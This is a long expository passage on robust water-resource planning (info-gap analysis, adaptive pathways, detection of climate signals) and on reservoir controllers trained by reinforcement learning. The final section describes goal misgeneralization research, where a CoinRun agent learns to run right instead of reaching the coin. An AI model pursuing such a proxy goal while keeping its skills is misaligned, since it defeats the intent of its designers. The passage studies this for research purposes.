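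Like the simulations in robust decision making, a stress test covers only the conditions that someone chose to include. Most studies vary two or three, often average temperature and precipitation. *Nonstationary Runoff Responses Can Interact With Climate Change to Increase Severe Outcomes* (John, Nathan and colleagues, 2022) varied five for the Goulburn River in Australia: average rainfall, temperature, the season in which rain falls, the strength of swings over several years, and the amount of runoff a given rainfall produces. The last had already changed during a drought from 1997 to 2010, when the same rainfall produced less runoff than before. This change would be a concept shift for a controller that predicts flow from rainfall.

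The researchers simulated how two groups of fish and two kinds of vegetation would fare. Average rainfall had the largest effect overall, so a study that varied only rainfall and temperature would have captured much of the ordinary variation. But all five conditions contributed significantly to the worst outcomes, which appeared only when certain changes occurred together. A planner concerned mainly with irreversible harm, such as the loss of a species, therefore needs to vary more conditions than one concerned with average performance.

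Each added condition multiplies the number of simulations needed. The five conditions in the Australian study made 51,840 combinations, which the researchers could simulate only with a fast, simplified model. The Colorado River model used for Colorado Springs takes nearly 40 minutes per run, so the same number of runs would take one computer almost four years.

The third step reintroduces projections, along with their weaknesses. In the Boston example, the advice to take no immediate action depends on giving equal weight to 39 model runs, although the stress test had found climates in which the system would fail. Defenders can answer that everyone sees exactly where the projections enter the analysis, and that planners with different beliefs can apply their own weights to the same map. This narrows a disagreement about the future climate to one about the probability of a few dangerous conditions.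 As with robust decision making, that may still not settle the choice.

The edge of the failing region can also serve as a trigger, either for a plan or for a learned controller that engineers have stress-tested in a simulator, but only if someone can tell when conditions have crossed it. For the reservoir's commitment of 80 units, the edge is a mean inflow of about 97, only 3 units below the old mean. Page's cumulative-sum test, tuned to a fall of that size and allowed one false alarm per century, would take about 45 years on average to detect it. A commitment of 70 stays within the limit until the mean falls to about 87, and the same test, tuned to that larger fall, would detect it in about 11 years. The more cautious commitment therefore tolerates a larger change, and the change that would make it fail takes less time to detect.

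## Planning studies: info-gap analysis and comparisons of the methods

In info-gap analysis, planners measure how far conditions can move from a best estimate before a plan fails, and prefer the plan that can withstand the largest error. They don't need the probabilities that decision scaling uses in its last step. If the best estimate of the reservoir's mean inflow is 100 units, a commitment of 70 units is more robust than one of 80, because it stays within the limit on shortfalls until the mean is 13 units below the estimate instead of 3.

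The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, of the Technion in Israel, developed the method. In his chapter of the book by Marchau and colleagues, he defines an info-gap as the difference between what decision makers know and what they need to know to decide responsibly.

### Letting the error grow

The analyst needs a model that gives the payoff R(q, u) of a decision q when the uncertain quantity turns out to be u. The decision maker sets a requirement m, the lowest acceptable payoff. The analyst then describes the uncertainty as a family of sets around the best estimate ũ, such as

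U(h) = {u : |u − ũ| ≤ h}, for every h ≥ 0.

Here h is the size of the possible error. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. There is usually no largest set, because the analyst does not know how wrong the estimate could be. The robustness of a decision is the largest error at which even the worst case in the set meets the requirement:

ĥ(q, m) = max { h : min over u in U(h) of R(q, u) ≥ m }.

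To find a decision's robustness, the analyst checks that the decision meets the requirement at the estimate, then widens the set of possibilities around that estimate until the worst case in the set fails the requirement.

Worst-case planning for a robust decision process reverses the info-gap procedure by starting with a fixed error and finding the best guaranteed payoff. When the reservoir earned 1 for each unit committed and lost 5 for each unit undelivered, planning for an error of up to 20 led to a commitment of 80 and a guaranteed payoff of 80. Info-gap analysis with a required payoff of 80 leads to the same commitment and shows that it tolerates an error of up to 20.

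The uncertain quantity can also be a whole curve. Suppose the managers trust the bell curve for yearly inflows near its centre, but not for inflows more than 20 units from the mean. According to the curve, the inflow falls short of a commitment of 80 units in 16 years out of 100. If the managers can accept a shortfall in 20 years out of 100, the commitment is still acceptable when the true probabilities of those dry years are up to 26% higher than the curve gives.

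A stricter requirement never leaves more room for error. Ben-Haim adds that a decision has no robustness at the payoff its best estimate predicts, because any unfavourable error would reduce that payoff. He therefore considers ranking decisions by their predicted payoffs unreliable. He presents this lack of robustness as a property of every info-gap analysis, but it holds only if the payoff falls as soon as conditions worsen. With the payoffs above, a commitment of 80 earns the predicted 80 at any inflow down to 80, so its robustness at that payoff is 20.

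### Preference reversals and windfalls

Which decision is most robust can depend on the performance required. Suppose rule A yields 90 at the estimated inflow and loses 3 for each unit of inflow below the estimate. Rule B yields 80 at the estimated inflow and loses 1 per unit.

| Requirement | Fall in inflow that A tolerates | Fall in inflow that B tolerates | More robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
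| 70 | 6.7 | 10 | B |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | neither |
| 78 | 4 | 2 | A |

A has the higher predicted payoff but loses its advantage once the inflow is 5 units below the estimate. The info-gap analyst therefore chooses A only when the requirement is above 75, while a planner who looked only at predicted payoffs would always choose it.

Errors can also be favourable. For a hoped-for payoff w, better than the estimate predicts, Ben-Haim defines opportuneness as the smallest error that makes it possible:

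β̂(q, w) = min { h : max over u in U(h) of R(q, u) ≥ w }.

A smaller opportuneness value is better because the windfall needs less luck. If A gains 3 for each extra unit of inflow and B gains 1, a payoff of 99 requires 3 extra units under A and 19 under B. Ben-Haim expects most designers to put robustness first, but suggests using opportuneness to break ties. This would favour A when the requirement is 75, where the two are equally robust.

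Reversals often arise when one option is new. Ben-Haim compares two designs for an electrical switch that must move a certain distance under a given force. The new design is expected to move 6 units and the established one 3, but the margin of error for the new design's stiffness is three times as large. The new design is more robust if the engineer needs more than 2.4 units of movement, and the established one is more robust if less will do. An operator faces the same kind of choice between a newly trained policy and an older one with a long record.

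Korteling, Dessai and Kapelan (2012), in *Using Information-Gap Decision Theory for Water Resources Planning Under Severe Uncertainty*, studied planning at South West Water, an English utility that promises to impose a hosepipe ban no more than once in 20 years. English utilities normally plan for one expected future and add a safety margin calculated from probability distributions for supply and demand. Korteling and colleagues instead let all the uncertain quantities worsen together and recorded how far they could worsen under each option before the utility broke its promise. Some options that did worse than others at small errors did better at errors beyond the range the usual margin covers. Measures to save water, including rainwater collection, could match or beat some new supplies, provided at least half the population adopted them.

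### Sniedovich's criticism

Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has spent years arguing that the method is neither new nor suitable for severe uncertainty. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007), he proved that every info-gap problem is a case of the maximin rule that Abraham Wald published in the 1940s, which is to choose the decision with the best worst case. In the proof, the planner chooses both a decision and an error size h, and then an opponent picks any u within h of the estimate. The planner scores h if the decision still meets the requirement and zero if it doesn't. The best score the planner can guarantee is the robustness of the most robust decision.

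He also proved that conditions far from the estimate don't affect the result. The analyst stops widening the set at the first failure, so the ranking is the same whether the possible conditions extend slightly beyond that point or a thousand times further. Sniedovich calls this a local analysis. Under severe uncertainty the estimate may be little better than a guess, and he sees no reason to expect a decision that works near a guess to work elsewhere.

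His online *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) include a diagram of two decisions that the method ranks the wrong way round. An example with invented numbers gives the same result. Suppose one plan works only when the inflow is between 88 and 112, and a second plan fails only when it is between 108 and 110. If the estimated inflow is 100, the first plan tolerates an error of 12 and the second an error of 8, so the method rates the first as more robust. But over inflows from 50 to 150, the first plan works in 24% of the range and the second in 98%.

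The choice of estimate can also determine the decision. In Sniedovich's 2007 example, an investor divides money between two securities and requires a return of at least 10. If the estimated returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first security. If they are 20 and 10, it is to put everything in the first, and if they are 10 and 20, it is to put everything in the second. An investor with good estimates should change the split in this way, but one who is guessing has no good reason to trust any of the three answers.

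Sniedovich has kept to this position. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (Sniedovich, 2012) equates info-gap robustness with the "radius of stability", a measure of how much disturbance a system can take near one operating point. He considers it unsuitable when the estimate is poor, the range of conditions is vast and nobody can say which conditions are more likely. In *Response to Burgman and Regan* (Sniedovich, 2014), he dates the measure to about 1960 and concludes that info-gap theory did not fill a gap in existing methods.

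### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim (2010) answers such objections in a list of frequently asked questions. He argues that the analysis is not local, since the sets usually expand without limit. He grants that a different best guess will usually lead to a different decision. But he says the analyst finds out how wrong the guess can be before the decision stops giving acceptable results, rather than assuming that the guess is right.

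He also argues that his method differs from maximin, because the two can lead to different choices. Suppose the planner in the example above knows that the inflow could fall 8 units below the estimate. In the worst case, A yields 66 and B yields 72, so a maximin planner chooses B. If the planner needs 78, neither rule can guarantee it over that range. The info-gap analyst then chooses A, which delivers 78 over a larger part of the range. A planner who has no idea how far the inflow could fall cannot apply maximin, but may still know the lowest acceptable payoff.

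For his last argument, Ben-Haim cites theorems showing that, under particular conditions, any change that makes a decision more robust also makes it more likely to succeed. The planner can then choose the decision with the best chance of success without knowing what that chance is, although it might still be very small.

### How far the estimate matters

Ben-Haim and Sniedovich are both right about maximin. Ben-Haim compares info-gap with a maximin planner who judges plans by their worst payoff, and the two methods can lead to different choices. In Sniedovich's proof, the planner instead judges plans by how large an error they can tolerate, and Ben-Haim accepts that maximin can always describe an info-gap choice in some such way. Whether info-gap is new affects its reputation, but it doesn't matter to someone choosing between two reservoir rules.

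Sniedovich has the better argument on locality. It does not help that the sets could expand forever if the analyst stops expanding them at the first failure. But his conclusion that the method is useless under severe uncertainty is too broad. When only one quantity is uncertain and less of it is always worse, the local ranking agrees with the global one. For example, with a requirement of 70 and an estimated inflow of 100, rule A works down to an inflow of 93.3 and rule B down to 90. B works wherever A does and also in some drier conditions, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities of different inflows. It also remains the more robust rule if the estimate moves to 95 or 110.

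Once two quantities are uncertain, the estimate can change which plan ranks as more robust. Suppose one plan fails when inflow drops below 92 and another fails when demand rises above 92. With estimates of 100 for inflow and 82 for demand, the first plan tolerates an error of 8 and the second an error of 10. If the estimated inflow is 105 instead, the first plan tolerates an error of 13 and becomes the more robust one. The ranking also depends on the analyst's judgement that a unit of error in inflow is equal to a unit of error in demand.

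Learned controllers raise both difficulties. They often respond to many inputs at once, and they can fail in odd places well inside their training range, as the second plan in the diagram example does. Their best estimate also comes from the training data, which a shift makes out of date. If the reservoir's mean has already fallen to 90 without anyone noticing, the commitment of 70 that seemed to tolerate a fall of 13 units can tolerate only 3 more. The analysis still correctly ranks 70 above 80, but it greatly overstates how much further the mean can fall.

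Some users of the method have tried to justify its focus on the estimate. According to Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011), Hall and Harvey added the assumption in 2009 that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. That assumption gives a reason to start from the estimate, but it also makes the method depend on a claim about likelihood. Ben-Haim insists that his sets don't indicate which of their members are more likely.

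A global measure does not need a best estimate, but it does need a boundary on the range of futures, and the share of futures in which a plan fails depends on where the analyst draws that boundary. An info-gap score does not change with the boundary, provided that the first failure lies inside it. This is an advantage to a planner who has a fair estimate but does not know where the range should end, though Sniedovich counts it as a flaw. A planner with several rival estimates can repeat the analysis from each and check whether the ranking of plans stays the same.

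### Comparisons of info-gap and robust decision making

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compares paths for greenhouse gas emissions using both info-gap analysis, of which Hall is a leading user, and robust decision making, which Lempert helped invent. In the study, the climate might cross a threshold and respond abruptly, and policymakers might learn about the threshold over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations.

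Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of analysis, the treatment of losses and gains, and the handling of imprecise probabilities. An info-gap analyst, for example, needs an estimate and a requirement before the first calculation, and measures possible losses and windfalls separately.

In a 2011 review of a draft of the study, Sniedovich argues that the researchers did not need a local analysis because they compared only four strategies in 2,662 futures and could have tested every strategy in every future. He complains that readers could not check the results because the draft omitted the payoffs, which came from a separate computer model. Both are fair points about the study's design. He also objects to the draft's statement that neither method strictly ranks the options, since Ben-Haim himself tells planners to choose the most robust one. Still, an analyst who shows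 decision makers the whole trade-off between requirement and robustness, instead of a single winner, relies less on any one score.

Matrosov, Woods and Harou compared the same two methods on water supply planning in 2013. According to Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, the methods selected different best plans. The choice of futures may be one reason. In the info-gap analysis, river flows moved away from their median in regular steps. When an analyst moves all the uncertain quantities in proportion, many combinations go untested, such as a severe drought with low demand. Leaving these out does not affect the info-gap score if every adverse change worsens a plan's performance, because the worst case in each set is then the one in which all the quantities are at their most adverse. But it can affect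 a score that counts successes across all futures, because successes in the mixed futures would count too.

Matrosov, Padula and Harou (2013), in *Selecting Portfolios of Water Supply and Demand Management Strategies Under Uncertainty*, instead compared robust decision making with economic optimisation, using the Thames water system. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, proposed a way to classify the main methods, including decision scaling and info-gap. Roach and colleagues report that the robustness measures in that study gave different rankings of the options, which fits the findings of McPhail and colleagues.

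### Local and global robustness in Sussex

Roach and colleagues designed their own study to compare local with global robustness. Their global method was robust optimisation, which searches for strategies that do well over a whole set of futures, so the study does not test robust decision making. It covered 50 years of water supply in an area of Sussex, in southern England. They combined 72 river flow sequences with four demand projections to make 288 scenarios. Each strategy was a schedule of new supplies, such as reservoirs, pipelines and desalination plants.

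They measured the risk of a water deficit by multiplying the share of days with a deficit by the total volume missing. They accepted any strategy whose risk was no higher than that of the existing system over the previous 50 years, when it would have had 20 such days and lacked 388 million litres in all. Global robustness was the share of the 288 scenarios in which a strategy was acceptable. For local robustness, they ranked the scenarios by severity, started at the middle and moved outwards to neighbouring scenarios as long as the strategy stayed acceptable. The score was the share of scenarios they reached. They applied the local test to 28,000 randomly generated strategies and used a genetic algorithm to search for the best strategies by the global measure.

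The info-gap strategies cost more than the global method's strategies at every level of robustness. Reaching a local score of just 2% took more than £60 million, because several hard scenarios lay close to the starting point. But the comparison favours the global method by construction. The global score counts every scenario in which a strategy succeeds, while the local score counts only those that an analyst can reach from the starting point, so the local score can never be higher. A local score of 60% is therefore a stricter requirement than a global score of 60%, and the extra cost doesn't show that info-gap planners waste money.

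Roach and colleagues explain how a single scenario can stop the search. In their example, one scenario has its worst deficit early, while a second has a greater overall risk but a later deficit. A cheap strategy that adds water late fails in the first scenario but would succeed in the second. Because the info-gap analyst stops at the first scenario and never tests the second, they prefer a more expensive strategy that copes with both. The problem comes from ranking 50-year sequences from mild to severe when they differ in timing as well as dryness.

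Every strategy with a robustness above 60%, from either method, included a new river intake with a small storage reservoir, and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir in winter. The methods differed mainly in the first large investment. The info-gap strategies often began with a £47.8 million reservoir that supplies 26 million litres a day. The global method's strategies more often began with a £36.7 million plant that reuses treated wastewater and supplies 19 million litres a day, and added smaller sources later. An early reservoir protects against early deficits, the ones that can end an info-gap search.

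The researchers also tested Sniedovich's worry about the estimate by starting the search from a milder and from a more severe scenario. The best strategies hardly changed, especially at high robustness, where the search covers so many scenarios that it includes all three starting points. Below 50% robustness, the milder start led to cheaper strategies. Roach and colleagues warn that the starting point could matter more in a more complex case. Their scenarios also all came from one set of climate projections under one emissions level. The search would have missed a shift outside that set from any of the three starting points, and so would the global method.

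Southern Water, the local utility, had built the river intake by 2015 and planned to add the pipeline, the reuse plant and an underground water store by 2026. Both methods favoured adding more water sooner. Roach and colleagues suggest this is partly because they tested many sequences of droughts, whereas the industry's usual approach assumes one smooth change in climate, and perhaps also because they looked 50 years ahead instead of 25.

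## Simulated controllers that adapt to monitored signals

Robust decision making, decision scaling and info-gap analysis help people choose a plan, which they can reconsider if it goes wrong. A controller needs a rule it can apply repeatedly without a new analysis each time. Water researchers have designed such rules for dams and reservoirs. The rules set each release of water, or the date on which a city builds a new supply, based on what instruments have recorded by then. Researchers test the rules by running each one through many simulated futures and counting its mistakes.

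### Adaptation as a control problem

Herman, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Climate Adaptation as a Control Problem*, review this work and put it in a common form. The state of the system, x, includes the water in storage and the capacity of dams and pipes. It changes from one step to the next according to

x(t+1) = f(x(t), a(t), e(t+1)),

where a(t) is the action taken and e(t+1) is what the outside world brings, such as inflow and demand. A policy π chooses each action from the information available at the time, a(t) = π(I(t)). The designer looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost over the planning period, often 30 to 50 years.

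The simplest solution is a timetable, such as "build the new reservoir in 2040", which ignores whatever happens in the meantime. A policy that responds to observations is harder to find. One method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last decision and needs a probability for every event. Another is policy search, in which the designer fixes the form of the rule, for example "expand when the 20-year average inflow falls below some level", and a computer tries many levels in a simulator. Policy search is closely related to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

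Deep uncertainty affects both methods. Herman and colleagues point out that a policy tuned on a set of scenarios reflects how often each kind of event occurs in that set. They therefore treat a long-term policy as advice on which first step best prepares for later ones, and planners will revise those later steps as they learn more. Rules for short-term operation, by contrast, are meant to be used without changes.

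A learned controller is usually in the second position, and it makes far more decisions than a planner. If it runs a check every minute with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will average 72 false alarms a day, though fast feedback also lets it detect a shift sooner. The greater difficulty is that there may be no person involved when it makes a decision. Planners can overrule a trigger that no longer makes sense, or argue about which measure of robustness to use, but for a controller someone has to settle those matters beforehand.

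### Adaptive pathways

Planners had a method for writing such rules before they described the problem as one of control. In 2013 Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described dynamic adaptive policy pathways, in which a plan consists of first actions, later options and the signals planners use to decide when to move from one to the next. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) explain in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that the method is meant to avoid lock-in, where an early choice closes off later ones. The first actions should be ones that planners are unlikely to regret in any future.

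A trigger has to leave enough time to act. Suppose the reservoir's managers have already cut the yearly commitment to 70 units, which keeps shortfalls to at most 20 years in 100 until the mean inflow drops below about 87. Their next option is to raise the dam, which takes ten years. If the mean is falling by half a unit a year, they must start building by the time it reaches 92. But they can only estimate the mean by averaging past years, and a 20-year average lags about ten years behind a steady decline. The average will be about 97 when the mean is 92, so they need to set the trigger at 97. However, if the mean had stayed at 100, a 20-year average would still be below 97 about a quarter of the time.

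The managers could soften this dilemma by dividing the option into stages. They could design the taller dam and buy the land after the first trigger, then wait for a second trigger before pouring concrete. This would let them stop partway, but Herman and colleagues note that building in stages costs more per unit of capacity.

### How reliably signals can be read in time

A pathway works only if someone can detect the signal in time to act. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) observe in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt* that researchers had proposed many quantities to monitor but had not settled how to design the monitoring system as a whole. They judge signals by their relevance, credibility and legitimacy. Relevance is statistical, and means that the long-term change can be distinguished from short-term variation in the signal. Credibility and legitimacy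 concern whether the people who must act on the signal will accept it.

Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, propose four criteria that planners can check before they adopt a system: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Completeness and parsimony conflict because a system that covers every source of uncertainty needs more signals, which are harder to interpret together.

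Even with a single signal, the designer must decide how many years to average. Herman and colleagues warn that a 10-year average of streamflow leads to more false alarms and a 50-year average to more missed changes. For the reservoir, suppose the trigger is an average inflow below 95 and inflows are independent from year to year. The table gives the chance that the average is below the trigger in a particular year.

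| Years averaged | Mean still 100 | Ten years after a fall to 90 | Twenty years after a fall to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 79% | 79% |
| 20 | 13% | 50% | 87% |
| 50 | 4% | 14% | 36% |

Robinson, Cohen and Herman (2020), in *Detecting early warning signals of long-term water supply vulnerability using machine learning*, simulated the large reservoirs of northern California under 97 climate projections for the years 2000 to 2100. They counted the reservoir system as vulnerable when its supply reliability, averaged over the past 30 years, was below a chosen limit. They used seven standard machine-learning methods to predict vulnerability up to 20 years ahead from long-term averages of quantities such as streamflow, snow, temperature and storage. To measure error rates, they trained each method on 96 projections, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each projection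 had been left out once.

With a limit of 76% and a warning time of five years, the methods missed 5% to 20% of vulnerable years in the median projection and gave false alarms in fewer than 10% of other years. In the hardest tenth of the projections, they missed at least 24% to 43% of vulnerable years, depending on the method, and gave false alarms in at least 40% to 55% of other years.

Even the good results somewhat overstate the methods' ability to predict, because a 30-year average ending five years from now includes 25 years that have already happened. At a warning time of 20 years, when only ten of the 30 years are known, the methods were no better than random guessing at avoiding false alarms in the hardest projections. Some were also no better than guessing at catching vulnerable years before 2040, when the climate signal was still weak and a warning would have left the most time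 to act.

The best single signal was usually the 30-year average of July storage in Oroville Reservoir, and five signals worked about as well as 500. Storage is informative because it adds up inflow and demand over time. It also depends on how operators run the reservoir, and the simulation kept those operations fixed. A controller that delivered less water after a warning would raise storage and switch the warning off, even though the river was as dry as before. Robinson and colleagues expect their trained methods to become less accurate as the system adapts.

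Chen and Herman (2024), in *Detection Time for Nonstationary Reservoir System Performance*, asked when a decline in performance would first stand out from natural variation. They combined the 97 climate projections with 36 land-use projections, which gave 3,492 futures for eight reservoirs in the same region. In each future, they used a statistical test to compare a moving 30-year window with the years 1951 to 2000. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm.

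In the median case, the test first detected a decline in the reliability of supply in 2058. In 14.6% of futures, it detected none by the end of the century. It tended to detect the most severe declines earlier. For flooding, the test detected no change in 65.1% of futures, but flooding may not have become worse in all of them, so this is not a miss rate. Many of the flooding detections were short-lived. About 35% of futures had one at some point, but only 12.9% had one at the end of the century. A few large floods can set off the test, and the detection ends when they drop out of the 30-year window.

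A manager who waited for statistical proof of change would therefore often wait until mid-century for water supply and indefinitely for floods. Chen and Herman argue that planners can instead act on weaker evidence if they can reverse the action, and should be most careful to separate lasting change from natural variation before building something permanent.

### Policies that change with the evidence

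Fletcher, Lickley and Strzepek (2019), in *Learning about climate change uncertainty enables flexible water infrastructure planning*, studied a dam for Mombasa, Kenya. A dam may stand for 100 years, and its owners will know much more about the climate halfway through than at the start. They updated the probabilities of future climates using 20-year averages of temperature and rainfall, and used dynamic programming to decide what to build and when.

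An example with invented costs shows what such learning is worth. Suppose a large dam costs 100, a small dam that engineers can raise later costs 85, and raising it costs another 30. Building small is cheaper on average if the chance of having to raise the dam is below 50%. That chance must include false alarms that lead the owners to raise the dam unnecessarily.

Fletcher and colleagues tested their policy on additional scenarios drawn in the same way as those used to design it. Herman and colleagues distinguish this kind of test, which shows whether a policy works only on its training scenarios, from a test under different assumptions, which shows whether it still works when the designers were wrong about the future. Of the 17 entries in their table of earlier studies, only three list a test on a broader range of uncertainties. Another three list a test on more scenarios of the same kind,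 two list other checks, and nine list no separate test of the finished policy, although three of those nine built robustness into the search.

The review also suggests diagnosing a failure by comparing the policy, in each test scenario, with one that has perfect foresight. If the policy with perfect foresight also misses the target, the available actions are too weak, and a better signal would not help. If it meets the target but the original policy fails even in its training scenarios, the original policy needs better information. If the original policy succeeds in training but fails in testing, it has fitted its training scenarios too closely.

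Most early studies specified in advance which signal the policy would monitor. Herman (2019), in *Policy trees for long-term adaptation*, instead proposed searching for a tree of yes-or-no questions. The first question might be whether the 20-year average inflow is below 95, and the next whether demand is above some level, with each branch ending in an action. *A Tree-Based Policy Search Framework for Dynamic Adaptation to Climate Change* describes a search that selects both the signals and the thresholds. An engineer can read the finished tree more easily than a neural network.

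Cohen and Herman developed the approach in a 2021 study that compared many ways of managing a water system on four objectives at once, according to Eos' *Managing strategic water resources in a changing climate*. They tested their policies on scenarios not used in training. Chen and Herman point out that such a test shows only indirectly whether a policy is reacting to lasting change or to natural variation.

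Another way to adapt a policy is to re-optimise it periodically. *Continuous re-optimization of reservoir policies as an adaptation to climate change* updated a reservoir's operating rule at fixed intervals and tested each new rule on the years until the next update. Water supply was more reliable than under the historical rule. This test is closer to what a deployed controller faces than a random split of scenarios, because each rule had to work in years that came after the data used to optimise it. However, a fixed schedule may update the rule too late or when nothing has changed.

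In a simulation of Oroville Reservoir, Sunkara, Herman and Giuliani (2026) used triggers instead of a schedule to decide when to retune the controller. An inner rule sets releases based on the water in storage, the day of the year and a five-day inflow forecast. An outer rule monitors long-term climate and demand statistics and the reservoir's recent performance, and triggers retuning of the inner rule when these cross certain thresholds. A computer search designed both rules together. The most important signals were demand, flood costs and mean annual flow, as Politecnico di Milano's *New publication on adaptive reservoir management under climate change* (2026) also reports.

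The researchers split their climate projections into a training set and a test set. On the test set, the adaptive rules did as well as the historical rule or better. But the historical rule is easy to beat because it never adapts, and the test projections came from the same collection as the training projections. The design also makes a false alarm more harmful. If a dry spell sets off the trigger, the computer retunes the rule on a few unusually dry years and may discard a better rule.

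A harsher test by Taylor and colleagues (2026), which CW3E's *Publication Notice* summarises, examined rules that release water from Oroville before a forecast storm. It used the floods of 1986, 1997, 2006 and 2017, each scaled up to a size expected once in 200 years. A weight that designers had to choose often affected the results more than the type of rule did, and its effect differed from flood to flood. Tuning a policy on one flood may therefore give little assurance that it will work on another of the same size. The scaled floods all kept the storm patterns of the past.

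### Reservoir controllers trained by reinforcement learning

In *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for the Bansagar Dam in India. Each controller received the water level and the rainfall of the preceding days, and chose how much water to release. Its reward depended on irrigation, hydropower and flood damage. They trained three algorithms in four simulators based on data from 2012 to 2018, then tested them on data from 2019.

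Two of the three algorithms did much better than a fixed schedule written by people. But a controller trained directly on the recorded data, instead of on a statistical model of the inflow, did poorly in the test year, 2019, even though its algorithm had learned efficiently. Wang and colleagues suspect that it had fitted the years it trained on. A statistical model generates variations on the record, so a controller trained on it cannot just memorize the record. The evidence is thin because there was only one test year and the researchers kept the best of five training runs. The test also doesn't show how the controllers would respond to a shift, because 2019 may have been much like the years before it.

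Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2024), in *Fill-and-Spill*, trained controllers for Folsom Reservoir in California on the record from 1955 to 2020. They added 100 artificial years to it, with some flows beyond the observed range but the same statistical pattern. Two types of algorithm met the reservoir's demands well. The study compared the controllers with past operation and a standard rule over the same 65 years, so the comparison does not show what would happen in a new regime.

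These controllers might also have trouble recognising a lasting change, because they received only the amount of water in storage and the month. Such a controller cannot distinguish low storage in June caused by one dry winter from low storage caused by a permanent fall in inflow, although it should wait out the dry winter and reduce deliveries if the fall is permanent. More training would not help, because the information is missing from the input. A long-term average of inflow would supply some of it, but the controller would learn to use that average only if its training included lasting changes.

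### What the planning methods could supply to a controller

*A Proactive Approach for Short-Term Reservoir Operations* (Wilson, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) discusses how methods for deep uncertainty might strengthen forecast-based operation of reservoirs. The paper is a proposal about decisions that human operators make. The idea that the three planning methods could also restrain a controller that acts alone is an inference from how the methods work, and none of the simulations described here tested it.

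Engineers could use robust decision making to set the conditions in which the controller may operate. They would run the learned policy through thousands of simulated conditions, find those in which it fails, and let it act alone only outside them. A controller needs a more cautious boundary than a planner does. In the earlier example of 1,000 futures, the box of all mean inflows below 95 was a useful summary for a planner. But a controller allowed to act everywhere outside that box would still fail in 78 of the other 625 futures, or 12%. Extending the box to all means below 100 cuts this to 4%, but the controller must then stand aside in 100 futures where it would have succeeded, instead of 32.

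Decision scaling could supply the triggers. Its last step is to work out how probable the failing conditions must be before action is worthwhile, and a controller can compare that figure with its own evidence. In the example of regret, cutting the commitment made sense once the probability of lower inflow passed 20%. If the managers start at 5%, reaching 20% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 4.75, or 1.56 on the logarithmic scale of Page's cumulative-sum test. With that threshold, the test would detect a fall in the mean from 100 to 90 in about 10 years and give a false alarm about every 43 years. If wrongly keeping the commitment were no worse than wrongly cutting it, the trigger would be 50% and the threshold 2.94. Detection would then take about 20 years, with false alarms about 235 years apart. The alarm's sensitivity would thus depend on the relative harm of the two errors,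 instead of a customary 5%.

Info-gap analysis could limit the size of the controller's actions. Each commitment tolerates a certain error in the estimated mean before shortfalls exceed 20 years in 100. The controller would be free to choose only commitments that tolerate an error as large as its data leave plausible. With n years of data, that error is about 33/√n units at 95% confidence, so the limit is

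largest commitment = estimated mean − 17 − 33/√n.

After 25 years that averaged 100, the controller could commit up to about 77 units. If an alarm then triggered it to discard the old data, and it had four years of new data that averaged 90, the limit would drop to about 57. The limit would recover to about 67 after 25 years at that average. Ben-Haim would object to the 95%, because info-gap analysis deliberately avoids probabilities. But a controller still needs some figure for the error, and without a probability the designer would have to choose one by judgement.

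The three parts would work together in the same loop. Outside its permitted region, the controller would switch to a fallback or defer to people, depending on how long the decision can wait. Inside the region, a trigger would determine when it changes policies, and the limit would apply to whatever policy was in use.

The boundary would not account for any failure that the simulator leaves out. The boundary is also of little use if the controller cannot tell when it has crossed it, as with the commitment of 80 units.

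Reservoirs may also make the idea look easier than it is. The commitment of 80 units fails in one connected region that two numbers describe, but the failures of a neural network with hundreds of inputs may not fit in any simple box. Schlumberger and colleagues also report that existing software for these planning methods has trouble with large problems.

A convincing test would train a controller in one simulator and run it in another that includes a mechanism the first lacks, such as warmer soil that absorbs snowmelt. It would run the controller with and without the three restraints, and measure both the water they withheld needlessly and the shortfalls they prevented.

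## Experiments with trained AI agents in changed environments

Most of the tests on simulated reservoirs used futures drawn from the same collection as the training data. In another kind of experiment, researchers train an agent in one environment, change something in it, and record what the agent does next. Because they know exactly what they changed, they can work out why the agent failed as well as how often.

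### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to reach a coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin on the way. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same points as going to the coin.

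Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but earns little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different one. Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path:

p_agent(path) > p_device(path).

An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns low reward and, on average, its paths are more probable under a mix of agents that each pursue some reward than under a mix of policies that nobody optimised for anything. An agent that gets stuck or runs into enemies has lost its skills instead. Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous than lost skills, since a skilled agent can reach worse outcomes than a clumsy one.

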